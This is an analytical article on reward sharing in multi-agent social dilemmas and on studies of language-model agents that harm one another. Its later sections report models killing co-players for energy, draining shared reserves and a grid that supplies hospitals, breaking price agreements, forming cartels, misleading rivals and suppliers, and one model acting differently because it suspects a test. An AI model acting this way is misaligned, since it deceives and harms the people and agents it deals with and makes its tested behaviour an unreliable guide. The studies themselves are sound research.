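Suppose five agents can each put one apple into a pot, which triples it and divides the result equally. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 apples, a net loss of 0.4, while each co-player gains 0.6. If every agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, contributing is worth $-0.4s+0.6(1-s)=0.6-s$ to the contributor. Agents therefore contribute if they keep less than 60% of their rewards, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

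The same calculation applies to tagging in the two-agent example. The victim loses 25 steps of reward, but has the apples to itself for the 5 steps the attacker spends chasing and aiming.

| Supply per step | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Tagging pays if agents keep more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 87.5% |

At an apple supply of 0.30, giving away an eighth of one's rewards is enough to remove the incentive to attack. At 0.20, the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, so only equal sharing removes it. Partial sharing, like the threat of retaliation, works best when apples are only slightly scarce and worst when an attacker has the most to gain.

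In a game with no such formula, researchers have to find the level by training agents. The 2025 paper first trains one agent alone and adds selfish co-players one at a time, which gives the agents selfish habits that may be hard to change. It then lowers $s$ step by step to find the largest value at which the group earns about as much as it ever does, allowing for chance differences between five training runs.

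| Environment | Agents | Self-interest level | Level for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | 0.20 |

In Commons Harvest, an agent that keeps 29% of its reward gives each of its six co-players about 12%, so it values its own apple two and a half times as much as a co-player's. Group earnings rose abruptly, from an average of 295 when agents kept 33% to 540 when they kept 29%. Returns on the open map in *SocialJax* jumped similarly.

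Results in Clean Up improved more gradually, from 3,646 at 33% to 4,613 at 25%. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned by eating them.

Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does well to eat green ones, because it benefits later when its co-players eat them too. Agents that trained with a full group from the start failed to learn this and ate mostly red mushrooms, because the benefit came much later. Low rewards can therefore result from a failure of learning even when the incentives are sound.

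The published levels are also approximate. When training started from an agent that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of $s$, though more slowly. The levels are better read as the amount of sharing needed to overcome selfish habits. They also concern the group's total reward rather than the number of attacks, so a group may stop over-harvesting at one value of $s$ and stop tagging at another.

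### Sharing agents among strangers

Agents that learn with shared rewards may later meet agents that didn't, as happens in the scenarios of the Melting Pot suite. In both versions of the suite, the researchers trained each algorithm once with individual rewards and once with a reward shared by the whole group.

Overall, the sharing agents scored lower than the selfish ones, but they did better in several social dilemmas. In Clean Up, only sharing agents learned to do significantly better than agents that moved at random. In the 2022 tests, they also did better than the selfish agents in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two of the three versions of Commons Harvest (Open and Partnership).

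They score poorly elsewhere partly because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. In a group of seven, an agent that eats an apple gains only one seventh of a point, the same as when anyone else eats one. It may learn to do nothing and collect its share of what the others earn, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. Partial sharing reduces this problem. In the self-interest experiments, groups that shared just enough to cooperate did better than groups that shared everything.

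Strangers can also exploit agents trained with shared rewards. In the 2021 tests of Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky (a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes), two of the three algorithms did about as well in training with shared rewards as with individual ones. But the versions trained with shared rewards scored closer to random among unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Every co-player in training had shared its rewards, so no agent had needed to defend itself.

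Leibo and colleagues also found that those strangers, the background players, usually earned more alongside sharing agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the sharing agents had not learned to do their part. In Chicken, sharing agents greatly increased the strangers' average return but made returns slightly less equal, probably because some strangers found no sharing agent to exploit.

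## Do language-model agents harm one another in such environments?

In simulations from 2025 and 2026, some language-model agents killed co-players for their energy, drained reserves they all needed, and undercut rivals right after agreeing on a minimum price. But these simulations provide less evidence than the experiments with trained agents about when harming others increases an agent's own reward, because a language model doesn't learn its behaviour from the environment's rewards.

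An agent trained in Gathering starts by acting at random and learns to fire more often mainly if firing leads to more apples. A language model starts with tendencies from the text it was trained on and from its developer's later adjustments. At each step, a program describes the situation in words, the model outputs an action, and the program carries it out. The model itself doesn't change. It may keep notes on recent steps, but it never goes through the thousands of episodes in which a trained agent would stop using an attack that loses it apples.

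Whether a language model attacks doesn't show whether attacking would increase its reward. To find out, researchers would have to compare the rewards of attackers with those of other agents, and few studies of language-model agents do. Reward sharing can stop trained agents from attacking, but it would have no effect on a language model unless the prompt mentioned it.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) put language-model agents into Melting Pot's Commons Harvest by converting their observations into sentences. One sentence reports that someone "was attacked" at a certain position, and another reports a ray beam from an attack. From these sentences, the agent can learn that the beam is a weapon, while a trained agent has only a numbered action and must learn what it does from its effects. The sentences give a position but no name,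 so they don't identify the attacker.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives agents an unusually direct reason to attack, because an agent that kills another takes its energy. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies when it runs out of energy. The prompt lists no energy loss for attacking, and an agent can attack in the same step as it moves. This corresponds to $k = 0$ in the earlier model of tagging, so any gain makes an attack profitable.

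In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and one that immediately killed the other could last about 20 more. The prompt gave the agents no goal, not even survival. A second version added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without giving the number of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials per model and prompt. On that basis, the results were:

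| Model | Trials with an attack | With an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing | With sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
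| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trials are enough to suggest that GPT-4o is more likely to attack than the Claude models. If two models were equally aggressive, a split of five attacks to none would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The effect of the extra sentence on GPT-4o is less certain, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks, since a model that attacks in 30% of trials has a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six.

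Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression in the original version reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler reading is that the model responds to how the prompt describes the situation. The extra sentence didn't change what an agent could gain or lose by attacking, so if the drop is real, something other than the payoffs caused it. The behavior of the models that never attacked also supports this reading, because they passed up free energy that would have roughly doubled their remaining time.

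The paper also links aggression to larger models, but its table gives little support for this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original prompt.

Some of the attacks may have been retaliation or self-defence. One agent explained that its energy was low and that the other agent had already attacked it. Fear of being attacked could also be enough to justify striking first here, if the chance of being attacked exceeded $k/T$. This threshold is zero when attacking uses no time or energy.

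This test doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because it has no matching version with plenty of food. Masumori and Ikegami also ran larger groups of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps in a world where energy sources grew back. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce and didn't attack.

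A model that shares energy in one environment may not share it in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 11 of the 12 two-agent trials, but it was among the eleven models that almost never gave energy away in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025). In that simulation, four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and an agent could give energy to another only if both were at the same table. Agents could also draw power from a grid that the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity led nearly half the models to draw from the grid substantially more often, although some did so often even when they had enough energy to survive without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. The victims were people outside the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have harmed each other.

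### Fighting as food runs short

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity more systematically. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a 9-by-9 grid and chose one action per turn, such as gathering, trading or attacking. An attack damaged another agent on the same square and used up one token, a resource separate from food. The listed rules don't give the attacker its victim's food, so it would benefit mainly from having less competition, as in Gathering.

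Pasichnyk varied only the upkeep, the amount of food each agent had to use per turn to stay alive. Eight sites each produced 3 units of food per turn, 24 in all. Dividing 24 by the upkeep gives the number of agents the food supply could support in the long run.

| Upkeep per turn | Agents the food could support | Attacks | Trades | Survivors | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
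| 4 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

The number of attacks fell as food became scarcer, mainly because agents died sooner and had fewer turns. Attacks made up about 12% or 13% of the 648 actions Pasichnyk reports at the lowest upkeep (2), and 9.5% of the 201 actions at the highest (7). Because the attack rate changed little, the experiment provides no evidence that greater scarcity made these agents more aggressive.

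That doesn't contradict the results from Gathering, because even the easiest setting had too little food for all sixteen agents, so there was no comparison with plentiful food. Each upkeep level above 2 had only one run, so the peak in trading at an upkeep of 5 is uncertain. The totals don't show whether attackers lived longer than other agents, so we can't conclude that attacking benefited them.

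In a separate run with an upkeep of 2, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce. No agent attacked another in 40 turns, and 12 of the 19 agents, including three offspring, survived. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking potential mates. But there was only one such run, and it also used a smaller grid and let agents send messages. Any of these changes, or chance, could have contributed to the lack of attacks.

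In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents used up energy by generating text and shut down when they ran out. Changing the setting from competitive to cooperative also changed their behavior greatly. They began donating energy to reactivate others, and some donated so much that they shut themselves down.

### Models that write the policy

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing every move itself. In Gallego's 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering. Three times, Gallego tested the program, showed the model the code and results, and asked for a better version. The results included either the average reward per agent alone or that average plus the four group measures (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace). In both cases, Gallego told the model to maximize the average reward.

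Gallego reproduces a program, written with reward-only feedback, that divides the map into ten vertical strips, one per agent, and adds a combat routine. An agent fires when one more hit will remove a rival straight ahead, and turns if turning will line up such a shot. It chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away and shoots at unhurt ones within two squares. It flees when it is one hit from removal.

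The program written with the group measures contains no combat. At each step, it assigns each square to the agent that can reach it first. Each agent then collects the apples in its own area, or waits there for new ones to appear. The borders move with the agents, so an agent that moves away from part of its area loses that part to whichever agent is now closest.

The two kinds of feedback led to similar scores in Gathering:

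| Model and measure | Reward only | Reward and group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, apples per step | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, equality | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, apples per step | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, equality | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each takes 25 steps to refill, so the agents could collect at most about 4.8 apples per step once the first crop was gone. Gemini's programs came within about 5% of that limit with either kind of feedback, so better coordination could have raised their scores only slightly. Claude's scores with the group measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the small difference between its averages is weak evidence that one kind of feedback works better. The printed programs come from representative runs, so we can't tell from them how often each kind of feedback led to combat.

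Combat couldn't have raised these scores, because all ten agents ran the same program and the score was their average reward. If one agent gained five apples by removing another that would have collected five, the average stayed the same, apart from the apples lost while aiming. As with a common reward, the victim's loss offsets the attacker's gain. The experiment therefore shows that a model may write combat code that can't improve its score, but it doesn't show whether combat would benefit an agent that used it against peaceful ones.

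The condition given earlier suggests that tagging would rarely increase an agent's own reward. With ten agents competing for the same scarce apples and a removal time of 25 steps, an attack increases the attacker's reward only if it takes less than about 2.8 steps. The two hits alone take two steps, which leaves less than one step to chase the target.

The prompt may have encouraged the combat code by supplying functions for listing "opponents" and aiming the beam, along with one called "exploitative_action". But the prompt also specified that all agents would run the same program, and its example program never fired the beam.

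A better test of private gain would mix different programs in one group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a design for social dilemmas. Each model writes some selfish strategies and some collective ones, and the researchers measure how the group fares as the share of selfish strategies grows. Because the model writes each strategy only once, the groups can contain hundreds of agents.

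### Using up a resource without attacking

Language-model agents can also harm each other when they have no way to attack. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, they share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, which collapses unless they limit their harvest. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups failed to prevent the collapse, and looks for the point at which newer models start to deplete a resource.

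In their experiment, four copies of a model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds. After using its own daytime surplus, each household still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per night, or 11 kWh for the group. An agent could request this energy from a shared reserve or reduce its household's use. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. The prompt included an instruction to maintain the household's own supply for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

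Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only how fast the reserve refilled. They calculated the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it refills fastest, as a fraction of that level. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure for a model is the average of ten runs.

| | Demand at 80% of the fastest refill | Demand at 100% | Demand at 110% | Demand at 120% |
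|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated selfish agents, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated selfish agents, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve while it could meet their full demand and depleted it when it couldn't. At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of 30 runs ended with the reserve almost empty. The reserve could supply up to 9.17 kWh per round, 1.83 kWh short of the group's demand. The agents could have avoided depleting it if each had used about 0.46 kWh less per night, under 5% of its household's night-time demand of 10 kWh.

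The agents held back somewhat. If they had always drawn the full 11 kWh, the reserve would have been empty by about the tenth round, even without any wear. On average, the reserve lasted 14 rounds with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT.

The last two rows of the table show what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated four purely selfish agents would do if each chose its best response to the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, the selfish agents would preserve the reserve for their own later use. With a factor of 0.90, they would drain it about as far as Grok did. Judged against the 0.95 result, the language-model agents harmed themselves as well as their co-players. Unlike an agent that takes the last apple from a crowded patch, they had no selfish reason to use up the reserve unless they gave much less weight to later rounds.

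The researchers don't claim that the models really discount the future this way. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning helped only one model. At the highest scarcity, Gemini's score fell from 0.46 to 0.10 when it reasoned for longer, while GPT's and Grok's scores didn't improve.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) added self-government to GovSim's fishery. Five agents could propose laws and vote on them, and software checked each proposal first. The laws could fine agents for taking too many fish, move resources between agents or expel an agent. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the chance that all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points.

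This advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't feed five agents. No law could then save everyone through fishing alone, so survival depended on earlier savings or on agents needing less. A treasury stocked in advance and longer reasoning each helped somewhat. When fish are plentiful, expelling an agent that takes too many can protect the stock for the others, but when there are too few, expelling any agent leaves more food for the rest. A vote to expel can then serve the same purpose as an attack in Oasis, where three agents share enough food for two.

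Neither experiment lets an agent attack on its own, so they don't show whether these models would have fought over the last of the resource.

### Rivals in a shared market

The most recent tests use shared markets. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Each model tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year, and the models can email each other. A model can take a rival's customers by charging less, mislead the rival or break an agreement with it, but it cannot remove the rival's machine.

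Models that agree on high prices cooperate at their customers' expense, but a model that breaks the agreement can also harm its co-players. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that all three bought for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch's report, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14.

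A simple example shows why undercutting is tempting. Suppose three models each run a machine, and 30 customers a day always choose the cheapest one, splitting evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each model sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If one model charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, while the others make nothing. If they match its price the next day, each model makes $6.40 and has the same reason to undercut again. As with a tag in Gathering, the gain lasts only while the rivals are out of the market. Real customers wouldn't all switch to save a cent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

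The models also broke other agreements. TechFeed, summarizing TechCrunch's report, attributes eleven violations to Claude Opus 5, two to GPT-5.6 Sol and one to Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Claude Opus 5 also offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

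Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But that figure matches the model's average on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model runs a business without competing models, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements was profitable or that Claude Opus 5 gained at its rivals' expense.

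Other models have tried to control or mislead their competitors. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, describes Claude Fable 5 planning to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Fable 5 faced Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to start price collusion. Steering a rival to an expensive supplier is closer to sabotage than undercutting is, because it raises the rival's costs without directly bringing in any customers.

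Later models didn't collude in the four games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September. All three deceived their suppliers, for example by inventing price histories or keeping goods they hadn't paid for. The suppliers are part of the simulation, not co-players. The average balances were:

| Model | Alone, six runs | In the Arena, four games | Difference |
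|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less in the Arena, as we would expect when machines at one location compete for customers. Much of this loss is probably a by-product of ordinary selling, like one agent picking an apple that another would have picked. To measure the effect of sabotage or broken promises, researchers would need to run the same models in the Arena with those options removed.

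Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 spent a solo run of Vending-Bench 2 wondering whether it was in a test. It recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and treated customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

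Fable 5.2 had no rivals in that run, so its caution is not direct evidence of how it would treat one. But a model that doubts whether its suppliers and customers are real may also doubt whether its competitors are, which could make it either more careful or more ruthless. Andon Labs' Petersson argues, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.
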